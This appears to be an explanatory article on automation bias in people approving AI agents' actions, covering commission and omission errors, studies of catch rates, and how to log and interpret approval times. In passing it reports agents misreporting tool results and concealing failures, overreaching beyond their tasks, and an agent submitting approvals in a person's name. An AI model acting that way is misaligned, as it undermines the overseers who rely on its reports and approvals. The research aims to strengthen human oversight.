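# Automation bias in human approval of AI agent recommendations, and how to measure it with composite indices

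## What automation bias means when a person approves an agent's actions

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it, even when contrary evidence is available. Psychologists described it in the 1990s while studying pilots, and the term now also applies to people supervising AI agents. These agents use a language model to carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line, a browser or a cloud account. Many agents stop at approval gates, where they must wait for a person to approve or reject a proposed action. These gates are useful only if the person's decision depends on what the action would do.

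*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked the coding agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a cloud role that grants full administrative control over the whole account, and an automatic check stopped it. Suppose the request had gone to a person instead, as a line of text with the role's name and two buttons. To judge it, the reviewer would have to recall the task, look up the role's permissions (which the name may not make obvious), find out whether a narrower role would do, and see who would end up with the access. These checks are easy and the information is a few clicks away, but they take minutes, while pressing "approve" takes a second.

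### Two kinds of error

The psychologist Linda Skitka studied automation bias for NASA with Kathleen Mosier. Her final report, *Automation*, distinguishes two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information, or despite other information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated system did not flag it.

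Approving the administrator role would be a commission error. An omission error would occur if the agent picked the right role but left an access key in a public file along the way, and the user never opened the file because the agent raised no request about it. An omission error of this sort leaves no entry in the approval logs. A good deal of agent activity also never reaches an approval gate. By Anthropic's count, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had, as of June 2026, written a rule that lets at least some shell commands run without a prompt. A measure that starts from approvals can therefore detect only commission errors.

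Some researchers define automation bias more broadly than others. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, include both errors and attribute them to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, use the term only for the response to incorrect advice, and treat missing advice as a matter of complacency. The disagreement matters little at an approval gate, because everything the person is asked to approve there is advice.

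### Where the concept came from

Mosier and Skitka began with cockpits because aircraft makers had automated them early to reduce human error. They suspected that the aids prevented some errors but allowed new ones. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulator trial that illustrates this. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. When the cockpit's alerting system then displayed a false fire message, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Asking reviewers whether they check recommendations is therefore a poor way to find out how they behave.

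The simulator study of professional pilots had no unaided group for comparison, so it is hard to say how much the automation contributed. Skitka made that comparison with 80 undergraduates and a much simpler task. Each flew eight short simulated flights, keeping a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressing buttons when the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always right.

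People with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it did not announce, while people without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Participants also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid was right on 88 events, so people using it performed almost exactly as well as the aid itself. An aid can therefore improve overall results even when its users show automation bias, so better results after a team adopts an agent don't show whether its reviewers are checking the agent's recommendations.

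These students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. It gave correct directives 94% of the time, but their average estimate was about 82%. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds, which fits the explanation that, with the aid present, watching the gauges no longer felt like their job.

A further experiment in the same report gives some reason to treat commission and omission errors separately. Telling participants explicitly about both kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but did not change omission errors. Neither adding a second crew member nor showing the word "Verify" next to each directive changed either kind of error. The "Verify" result is discouraging for approval gates, many of which are little more than a dialog box with a similar message.

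Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) is the most influential attempt to explain these findings. Earlier work had mostly treated automation bias as a fault in decision making and complacency as a fault in monitoring, and had studied them separately. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. On this account, a person can miss a gauge that contradicts the automation, even when it is right in front of them, because their attention is elsewhere. This can happen without any mistaken belief about the automation, which is consistent with students following an aid they underrated.

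Researchers have since applied the idea well beyond the cockpit. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine it in incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defence systems, and treat it as a general problem for putting AI into use.

### What automation bias is easy to confuse with

Complacency is too little monitoring of a system that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey found that it appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A developer who writes one part of a program while an agent works on another is in this position. Complacency can occur without any recommendation, such as when nobody looks at what the agent is doing between requests. Automation bias concerns how people use the system's output to decide what to do.

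Approval fatigue is the decline in checking as approval requests pile up. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who approve prompt after prompt to keep an agent going and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Fatigue develops over time, so a reviewer who approves a wrong action on the first request of the morning may well be showing automation bias but is very unlikely to have approval fatigue. Detecting fatigue requires comparing the same person's early and late decisions.

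Justified trust is harder to separate from automation bias, because it can produce the same click. Sometimes a check takes more time than it saves. Suppose 3% of an agent's recommendations are wrong and a check always finds the mistake. If a mistake takes one minute to undo, a check saves on average 0.03 × 60 seconds, or about two seconds, so spending half a minute on it wastes time. If a mistake takes 16 working hours to repair, the same calculation justifies a check of almost half an hour. It can therefore be sensible to approve a harmless file search at a glance but not an administrator role, even if the agent is equally reliable at both.

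Even a reviewer whose trust is justified will therefore approve some wrong recommendations, so one bad approval proves little about the reviewer. Better evidence comes from many decisions, which can show whether the reviewer checks more carefully when more is at stake and whether the recommendations they reject are the ones that should be rejected.

### Four outcomes and two rates

Describing that pattern requires knowing whether each recommendation was sound or wrong and whether the reviewer approved it. These combine into four possible outcomes.

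| | Sound recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer approves** | Correct approval | Commission error |
| **Reviewer rejects** | False rejection | Catch |

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer rejects. The false rejection rate is the share of sound recommendations that a reviewer rejects. Each rate is calculated from a single column of the table. The approval rate, which most logging systems can report without further work, combines both columns.

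Two reviewers can have the same approval rate but catch very different numbers of errors. For example, an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and two reviewers each approve 970 of them. Reviewer A rejects the 30 wrong ones, while Reviewer B rejects 30 sound ones and approves all the wrong ones. The last column gives rounded expected counts for someone who rejects 3% at random without reading anything.

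| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, approved | 970 | 940 | 941 |
| Wrong, approved | 0 | 30 | 29 |
| Sound, rejected | 0 | 30 | 29 |
| Wrong, rejected | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 3.1% | 3% |

The reason is plain from the algebra. Write *w* for the share of recommendations that are wrong, *C* for the catch rate and *F* for the false rejection rate. Then

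approval rate = (1 − *w*)(1 − *F*) + *w*(1 − *C*).

Knowing the approval rate and *w* exactly still leaves one equation with two unknowns, the catch rate and *F*. If *w* is 3% and the approval rate is 97%, the catch rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on *F*. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, and that figure alone is consistent with every column of the table.

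Overall accuracy is not a much better guide. Reviewer B makes the right decision 940 times out of 1,000, but approving everything unread would be right 970 times.

The random column describes someone who does not look at the recommendations. They reject sound and wrong ones equally often, so *C* and *F* are the same apart from chance. This holds however strict the person is. Rejecting half of everything at random gives a catch rate of 50% and a false rejection rate of 50%, which protects no better than flipping a coin. Checking produces a gap between the two rates. Automation bias concerns how approval responds to error, so an approval rate cannot measure it unless one also knows which recommendations were wrong.

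A low catch rate also does not by itself establish automation bias, because the definition requires that contrary evidence was available. In Skitka's experiment it always was, since the gauges sat beside the aid and were never wrong. But if a reviewer approves a wrong action that no reasonable inspection would have exposed, that miss goes in the same cell of the table as one where contrary evidence was available.

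### What agents add to older decision aids

With agents, that second kind of miss is likely to be common. A pilot can check a cockpit aid against the engine's own instruments, but a person reviewing an agent's request often depends on the agent for both the recommendation and the evidence. By the time the request appears, the agent may have read dozens of files, changed its plan twice and called several tools. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce these intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Some of the record may also be false, because agents sometimes invent tools, misreport what a real tool returned or give reports that conceal failures. Reviewers respond by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who took an agent's stated plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and who assumed that code was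 correct once it had passed its tests.

Their paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Much of its case rests on older automation research and on developers' accounts of their own work, so it is better evidence that the conditions for automation bias are present than of how strong the bias is. Those conditions are not in much doubt. One is the number of requests. Anthropic writes that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. A pilot, by contrast, may go a whole career without a real engine fire warning. Anthropic had reason to stress the burden on developers, because it was arguing for replacing most of those prompts with an automatic check.

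When a person approves an agent's request, the action starts at once, with no further human step. With older aids, a person usually had to carry out the recommendation themselves, which gave them another chance to notice a mistake. In a cockpit, for example, several more human steps would have followed the approval. An agent may delete files, move money or make private data public, and some of these actions can't be undone.

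The reviewer's position has also changed, because an approval gate usually sends its requests to the user who gave the agent the task. The person overseeing the work is therefore also waiting for it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this person has to pursue their own goal, grant permissions, judge whether the agent's choices are accurate and safe, and foresee the possible consequences. The incentives favor approving without checking, since checking delays the reviewer's own task immediately, while the harm from a wrong approval may come weeks later and may fall on somebody else.

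## How often people approve wrong recommendations

In 2026 Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request among routine ones. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built only for it. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

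Only 143 of the 1,053 testers blocked the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The other 910 approved it. With this many testers, sampling error could move the rate by about two percentage points either way, so the doubts about it concern the study's design rather than its sample size.

The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue probably explains the difference, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random, and testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

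Anthropic also gives no false rejection rate for the testers. Users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers rejected harmless prompts about as often, they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones only weakly at the start (rejecting 17% against 3%) and hardly at all after 50 prompts (5% against 3%). This comparison is rough because the 3% comes from different people doing different work.

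The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, which would make them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more attentive. Anthropic calls them professional testers but doesn't report how many of them could read a shell command. The company's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, so most were recognizable as dangerous, though perhaps not to these testers. If a tester couldn't tell what a command would do, approving it is only weak evidence of automation bias.

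A low human catch rate also helped Anthropic's case for replacing most of the prompts. The software developer Simon Willison recalls that Cat Wu of Anthropic told a conference audience a month earlier that evaluations were coming, and that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". Anthropic's interest in the result doesn't make it wrong, but a different choice of commands or environment could easily change the number. The study is good evidence that people can miss most dangerous commands in a stream of routine prompts, but much weaker evidence that a team reviewing changes to its own production systems would miss 86% of the dangerous ones.

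### What users do in ordinary work

Anthropic's usage data come from people working on real projects, but nobody knows which of the recommendations were wrong. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't simply approve everything. Anthropic thinks people scrutinize plans more closely, which is plausible because a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. But users may also find more to object to in a plan than in a request to run the tests, and they can reject a plan to ask for a different approach.

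The 97% approval rate also covers only the prompts people still see. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point used the mode that bypasses permission checks or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. These settings probably remove from the data many users who would have approved everything, along with many routine commands that deserved approval. People still approve 97% of the remaining prompts, even though both removals should make rejections more common.

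Some harmful actions get through manual approval. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe action that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a production database. This rate applies only to flagged sessions, and calculating how often users catch such actions would require knowing how many they rejected.

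### Pathologists with a second opinion

The testers in Anthropic's study had no special stake or known expertise in the task. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied 28 people with expertise in theirs: 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumor cells, which laboratories need to know before running certain genetic tests. Each participant judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged them again with an AI system's estimate on the screen.

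Rosbach and colleagues used a real AI system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. They considered an estimate correct if it fell on the same side of the 25% threshold for direct DNA sequencing as the true value. They counted automation bias only when a participant was right at first, the AI was wrong, and the participant then gave a wrong answer.

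The 28 participants made 560 assessments with the AI. In 67 of them, they moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with it. Of these changes, 38 introduced a mistake and 29 corrected one. Dividing 38 by 560 gives the reported automation bias rate of about 7%. The AI still brought estimates closer to the true values on average, with the mean error falling from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points when there was no time pressure.

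Some of the 38 errors may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists' estimates of tumor cells vary a good deal, and a person who judges a borderline image twice may give one estimate above 25% and one below. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the experiment can't show how many of the changes came from ordinary inconsistency.

For half of the images in each round, participants had a 10-second countdown. They made 19 of the 38 errors with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not change how often they adopted wrong advice. In those cases, however, the average distance from the true value rose from 19.42 to 27.79 percentage points. Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far people moved toward the AI's estimate:

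reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|).

Someone who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. A measure of only whether people adopted the advice would not have detected this effect.

A total of 38 errors is too few to rule out a moderate effect on how often they occur, and a countdown does not closely reproduce the pressure of a hospital's backlog. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) also noted in the first short report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, that participants were largely unwilling to adopt advice that contradicted their first judgment, whether or not the advice was correct.

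### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used a similar design in *What is Human in Judgment?* to test whether future army officers are more prone to automation bias than other people. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger with some university education. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer.

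The main analysis used the easier rounds with advice from the algorithm, where participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and members of the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). In a further analysis limited to trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI caused the difference, but say that they can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. The public did barely better than guessing, so following an algorithm may be sensible for them. The gap remained in the analysis that adjusted for practice scores, though five practice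 trials are a crude measure of skill.

The cadets' response to information about the source is better evidence that they used the advice well, because trust should depend on how reliable the source is. They switched in 8.5% of trials when told that the source had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public showed no clear difference, switching in 11.7% and 11.4% of trials respectively.

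The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure can't serve as a false rejection rate because much of it is probably agreement. The paper counts advice as followed only if the participant switched answers, and participants who already had the right answer had no reason to switch. The trial totals match the number of all easy rounds with algorithmic advice, including those where the algorithm agreed with the participant.

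### Approving what nobody asked for

An agent's request can be wrong because it goes beyond the task, even if it isn't dangerous. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people who don't work in software would stop such requests. In August 2026, 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions. The task required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

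The permission system had three versions. In the first, 34 participants approved or rejected every action. In the second, a model let eight required actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to 44 participants. In the third, the remaining 35 participants wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

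People who reviewed every action approved 96 of 238 overreach requests (40.3%) and 94.1% of the required actions. Their catch rate was about 60% and their false rejection rate about 6%, so they could tell the two kinds of action apart, though imperfectly.

People who wrote their own rules still approved 133 of the 199 overreach requests that reached them (66.8%). They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put off the decision. These included 23 of the 35 rules on private information, where "never" would have blocked nothing the task required.

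The 66.8% is not directly comparable with the 40.3%, because the rules filtered the requests. People who wrote "never" didn't see a prompt for those actions, and they would probably have rejected many of them. But this doesn't explain the whole gap. If everyone who wrote "never" would have rejected the action, and everyone who wrote "allow" would have approved it, the group with rules would have approved 148 of all 245 overreach actions, or 60%. That is still about 20 points more than the people who reviewed everything.

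Yan recruited more participants for the group with rules after the random assignment, but the result was similar among those recruited at first. The versions differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why these participants approved more. The difference in overreach blocked between this group and the group with the model's review was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

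Not all of these approvals were necessarily mistakes. Among people who reviewed everything, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many people would welcome it. Without that action, their approval rate for overreach falls from 40% to 32%. Comparing approvals with what participants had said beforehand gives stronger evidence of bias. In the group with rules, 56 overreach requests matched examples that the same person had earlier said an assistant should never carry out, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, but the actions had not become any safer.

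### Why the rates cannot be compared

Much of the difference between the 7% mistake rate reported for pathologists and the 86% reported for Anthropic's testers comes from the studies using different denominators.

| Study | What it counts | What it divides by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approvals of a dangerous command | 1,053 dangerous commands | 86.4% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Correct answers changed to match wrong advice | 560 assessments, with right or wrong advice | 6.8% |
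| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Switches to a wrong answer | 516 easy trials, with right or wrong advice | 3.9% |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | Switches to a wrong answer | 1,592 easy trials, with right or wrong advice | 9.0% |
| Yan, every action reviewed | Approvals of overreach | 238 overreach requests | 40.3% |
| Yan, own rules | Approvals of overreach | 199 overreach requests that the rules passed on | 66.8% |

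With *C* again the catch rate and *w* the share of recommendations that are wrong, people approve 1 − *C* of the wrong recommendations, while the share of all decisions that are commission errors is

*w*(1 − *C*).

The second figure can be small because reviewers are careful or because the system is rarely wrong. Suppose each of Anthropic's testers had seen 50 prompts, one of them dangerous. Dividing by all prompts would give an error rate of 0.864 / 50, or 1.7%. The testers would then look four times as careful as the pathologists, even though they had caught no more dangerous commands than they actually did.

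The 38 errors in the pathology experiment make up a larger share when the denominator includes only wrong advice. The size of the increase depends on how many of the 20 images the AI placed on the wrong side of the threshold. The counts below are illustrative.

| Images on which the AI was wrong | Assessments with wrong advice | 38 errors as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 68% |
| 4 | 112 | 34% |
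| 6 | 168 | 23% |
| 10 | 280 | 14% |

In the West Point paper, the rates for all easy trials are 3.9% and 9.0%. The adjusted rates for trials with wrong advice are roughly twice as high, as expected if about half of the advice was wrong.

Even with the same denominator, the studies would define errors differently. The pathologists and the cadets answered before they saw any advice, and only a change of answer counted as an error. If a cadet and the algorithm both misidentified an aircraft and the cadet kept the wrong answer, that did not count as automation bias. At an approval gate, the person gives no earlier answer, so accepting the wrong recommendation would count only as an approval.

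Wrong recommendations were also more common in Yan's simulated day, where seven of the 18 actions were overreach. Participants who reviewed everything therefore had plenty of reasons to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command, in some cases after more than 50 other prompts. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions of everyday actions, which are easier to judge than commands. Any of these differences could explain the gap between catch rates of 60% and 14%, so the gap doesn't show that people outside software are better reviewers.

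The share of wrong recommendations that people approve is the more useful figure for measuring a team's reviewers, because it doesn't automatically improve when the agent makes fewer mistakes. The share of all decisions in which someone approves a wrong recommendation is useful for estimating how many errors will get through in a month. A report of either figure should include the counts, so that readers can tell which one it is.

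### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Medicine was the most common field. The experiments used several measures, including whether people agreed with wrong advice, whether they changed their answers and how much weight they gave to advice, so the review can't produce one overall rate. It is more useful for identifying which conditions affect automation bias.

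Reliance on wrong advice increases most consistently when people trust the system and when the advice is hard to check. High workload adds to the effect, as does seeing the advice before forming a judgment. Agudo and colleagues found that people who saw an AI's assessment of a defendant's guilt before making their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Approval gates show the recommendation first by design, so experiments in which people answer first may understate how often approvers accept wrong recommendations. However, people who answer first may cling to their own mistakes.

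Professional experience is the best-supported protection against approving wrong recommendations, but it is only partial. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with AI ratings. The accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% when the ratings were correct to 19.8% when they were wrong, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that pathologists with more years in the field relied less on the AI.

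The evidence on confidence is less consistent. In a study by Bond and colleagues of doctors reading heart traces, confidence predicted accuracy for cardiology fellows but did not protect less experienced doctors. Jacobs and colleagues found that psychiatrists were about equally confident whether the AI's recommendation was right or wrong. The results may conflict partly because of when researchers ask about confidence. In the pathology experiment, people who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less, while those more confident in their answers with the AI relied on it more. Reading a recommendation may itself make a reviewer feel sure.

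Explanations also have a mixed record. In several experiments that Romeo and Conti reviewed, explanations made people trust the system more without helping them notice its errors. Some explanations were too complex to use, and others were so simple that they misled people when the AI was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes and found that explanations sometimes reduced overreliance, especially when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. These findings fit together reasonably well if what matters is how much effort checking takes, since an explanation can make a recommendation sound more convincing without making it easier to check.

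Attempts to make people check recommendations have had some success. Buçinca and colleagues tested designs meant to prevent quick acceptance, such as making people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion or wait for it to appear. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but liked them less. In a hiring task, Kupfer and colleagues found that telling people about possible errors led them to check more, while stressing their responsibility made no significant difference. The result for responsibility seems to conflict with Skitka's finding that students who felt they could off-load responsibility made more errors. Feeling responsible may still reduce errors, even if telling people they are responsible has little effect.

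Time pressure also has different effects in different tasks. Cao and colleagues found that people with less time for a final decision stayed closer to the AI's answer, but were better able to resist it in a spatial reasoning task. The pathologists under a countdown moved further toward the AI without making more errors at the threshold. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier research in which time pressure reduced reliance on automation, perhaps because consulting an aid also takes time.

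In an earlier study of 9,000 adults with the same aircraft task, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while those who knew least tended to avoid it and those who knew most used it best. The comparison with West Point cadets found no significant effect of AI background after accounting for group membership and other factors. But that analysis looked for a steady rise or fall, so it could miss a peak at intermediate levels of AI knowledge.

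Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Their participants made decisions about teachers' employment, assessed police incidents or diagnosed mental health problems, and mostly accepted advice that matched what they already believed. The researchers attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports an existing view. Romeo and Conti reply that the three studies can't explain why some people follow wrong advice despite their doubts, such as the radiologists in a study by Gaube and colleagues, who rated AI advice as poorer in quality but relied on it anyway. At an approval gate, a developer may approve a wrong command because the agent proposed it or because they would have typed the same command themselves, and the log entry would be the same in either case.

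## Approval speed: what to record and how to read it

A log can record how long someone took to approve a command, but not why they approved it. Approval time is a proxy for checking, which nobody can observe directly. Short times are more informative than long ones. Someone who approves a long request in two seconds almost certainly didn't read it in that time. If they take ten minutes, they may have studied it or left their desk.

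Some proposals would still rely a good deal on approval speed. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) suggest that a bank should describe an agent as working under human approval only if the log shows that reviewers take time over requests, sometimes edit them and sometimes reject them. If reviewers accept requests reflexively, they would classify the agent as more autonomous, even if its settings require approval. Their working draft lists the distribution of approval times as one possible indicator but doesn't test how well it works.

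### What to record

A gate should record three timestamps for each request: when it appeared, when the person opened it and when they decided. Suppose a request appears at 9:00, and a developer comes out of a meeting, opens it at 11:40:10 and approves it at 11:40:18. The approval took more than two and a half hours from when the request appeared, but only eight seconds from when the developer opened it.

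Existing records often don't show when the reviewer started reviewing. When someone approves a code change on GitHub, GitHub records the account, the version of the code, the verdict and the time of the verdict. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined 786 such changes at Bashi AI, a London startup whose developers work largely through coding agents. The time from the opening of a change to its first approval was a poor measure of review time, because people and agents often open a change before they have finished writing it.

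The log must also record who or what submitted the decision. In the last weeks of Manji's study, the technical lead's account approved 86 changes, not counting those from an automatic updating tool, and an agent submitted all 86 approvals. Most of its approval commands ran a script that approved a change once its automatic tests had passed. The timing of those approvals depended on the tests, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading the changes.

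Request length is hard to record accurately because a short request can run a lot of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which takes a second to read but runs whatever is in the script. The recorded length should include the script, which the reviewer should be able to see.

Even then they may not read it. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* describes a one-minute browser game in which players sort dangerous commands from harmless ones. Two thirds of players approved `npm run analyze`, although the malicious script it ran was on the screen above the prompt. Across more than 40,000 plays, people made about ten decisions per game, or one every six seconds. Players racing a clock with nothing to lose aren't a good guide to behavior at work, but six seconds isn't long enough to read much code.

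To capture risk, the log should record at least what each action can change and whether anyone can undo it. Hsu and colleagues sort agent actions into twelve classes on roughly this basis, from reading data to moving money and changing access rights. A fixed rule should assign the class rather than the agent, since an agent that misjudges an action may also mislabel its risk.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists other ways in which approval requests differ, including how much the person approves at once, which responses they can choose and how much information they see. Times from different kinds of request are hard to compare. Eight seconds might be enough for one small file edit but not for a plan that replaces twenty separate prompts. The log entry for the developer's request might look like this:

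| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Appeared | 09:00:00 |
| Opened | 11:40:10 |
| Decided | 11:40:18 |
| Time with the window in the foreground | 8 seconds |
| Decision | Approved, this time only |
| Submitted by | A person, in the approval window |
| Length | 300 words, all new to this reviewer |
| Risk | Changes access rights, hard to undo |
| Requests decided with the same click | 1 |

The last field matters because a single click can approve fifty requests. Dividing the time by fifty gives an average, but the person may have read one request carefully and ignored the rest.

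### What distorts the times

Recorded approval times are too long when a reviewer leaves the window open while doing something else. If nine approvals take four seconds each and one takes 40 minutes, the mean is about four minutes but the median is four seconds, so the median is the safer summary. Recording whether the window was in the foreground makes it possible to exclude some idle time. Stopping the clock when the mouse and keyboard are inactive is riskier, because people may not touch either while reading.

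Reviewers approve faster when they already know what a request contains, as a developer who has watched the agent work may. At Bashi AI, new commits often canceled an approval, so the reviewer had to approve again. This happened 106 times in the last weeks of the study, and in 29 of those cases the new commit had only brought the change up to date with the main code. One engineer told Manji that reapproving an unchanged diff (the list of edited lines) took "close to zero effort". These quick approvals are sensible, but they look careless in a log that doesn't record the earlier approval.

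A quick approval may also follow reading done elsewhere. One afternoon, an engineer at Bashi AI approved eight related changes in ten minutes. They totaled 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, so reading them all in that time would have meant covering more than two lines a second. But the engineer may have read them beforehand. One of the company's two reviewing engineers also said that review agents read the diff and ran the tests, and the engineer then checked their findings. The approval times don't show whether the engineer read the changes beforehand, checked the agents' findings, or approved all eight unread.

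### Three ways to turn times into a signal

The simplest method is a fixed cut-off, such as flagging every approval that takes less than five seconds. It needs no information about the request, so it can't account for some requests taking longer to review than others. Five seconds is enough to check a familiar file search but far too little to read a 300-word proposal.

A reading floor adjusts for this by setting a minimum time for each request according to its length. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, a 300-word proposal takes

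300 / 238 × 60 ≈ 76 seconds.

A reviewer who approves a 300-word recommendation after eight seconds cannot have read all of it in the approval window, because that would require reading 2,250 words a minute. At the average rate, they would have read about 32 words.

The average rate is a poor floor, though, because roughly half of readers are faster. The table shows how the time to read 300 words changes with the rate. The figures for skimming and scanning are estimates by the reading researcher Ronald Carver, and the limit of 1,000 words a minute comes from a review by Rayner and colleagues that Brysbaert cites.

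| Kind of reading | Words a minute | Time for 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the range for most adults | 175 | 103 seconds |
| Average | 238 | 76 seconds |
| Fast end of the range for most adults | 300 | 60 seconds |
| Skimming for ideas | 450 | 40 seconds |
| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 28 seconds |
| Limit beyond which understanding suffers severely | 1,000 | 18 seconds |

Eight seconds is too short on every row. A 45-second approval is less clear, because that's long enough to skim the proposal but too short for most people to read all of it. A floor based on 450 words a minute would flag few people who had read everything, but would miss some who had only skimmed.

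These rates come mostly from university students reading ordinary prose in their own language. Brysbaert left out studies of proofreading and of studying a text for facts. Those tasks are closer to what a reviewer does, so a proper check will usually take longer than the floor. The estimates varied much more for short texts than for long ones, and a shell command isn't prose. A reading floor is therefore most useful for written plans and explanations, and of little use for one-line commands. If 250 of the 300 words are the same in every request, the floor should count only the other 50, which take about 13 seconds to read at the average rate.

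Another method is to look at whether a reviewer's time rises with length and risk. The practitioner blog tianpan.co argues that if approvals take a flat two seconds however complex the action, nobody is reading. This is an opinion without data behind it, but it's easy to turn into a measurement. For each reviewer, one can fit

log(time) = *a* + *b* × log(length) + *c* × risk,

where risk is 1 for high-risk requests and 0 for the rest. The number *a* reflects the person's usual pace, so the method doesn't penalize people for being quick in general. The number *b* shows how much their time rises with length, and *c* how much it rises with risk. With natural logarithms, a *c* of 0.69 means that they spend twice as long on a high-risk request as on a low-risk one of the same length. If *b* and *c* are both near zero, the reviewer takes about the same time over everything.

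The three methods can disagree about the same people. In this invented example, the floor assumes 450 words a minute.

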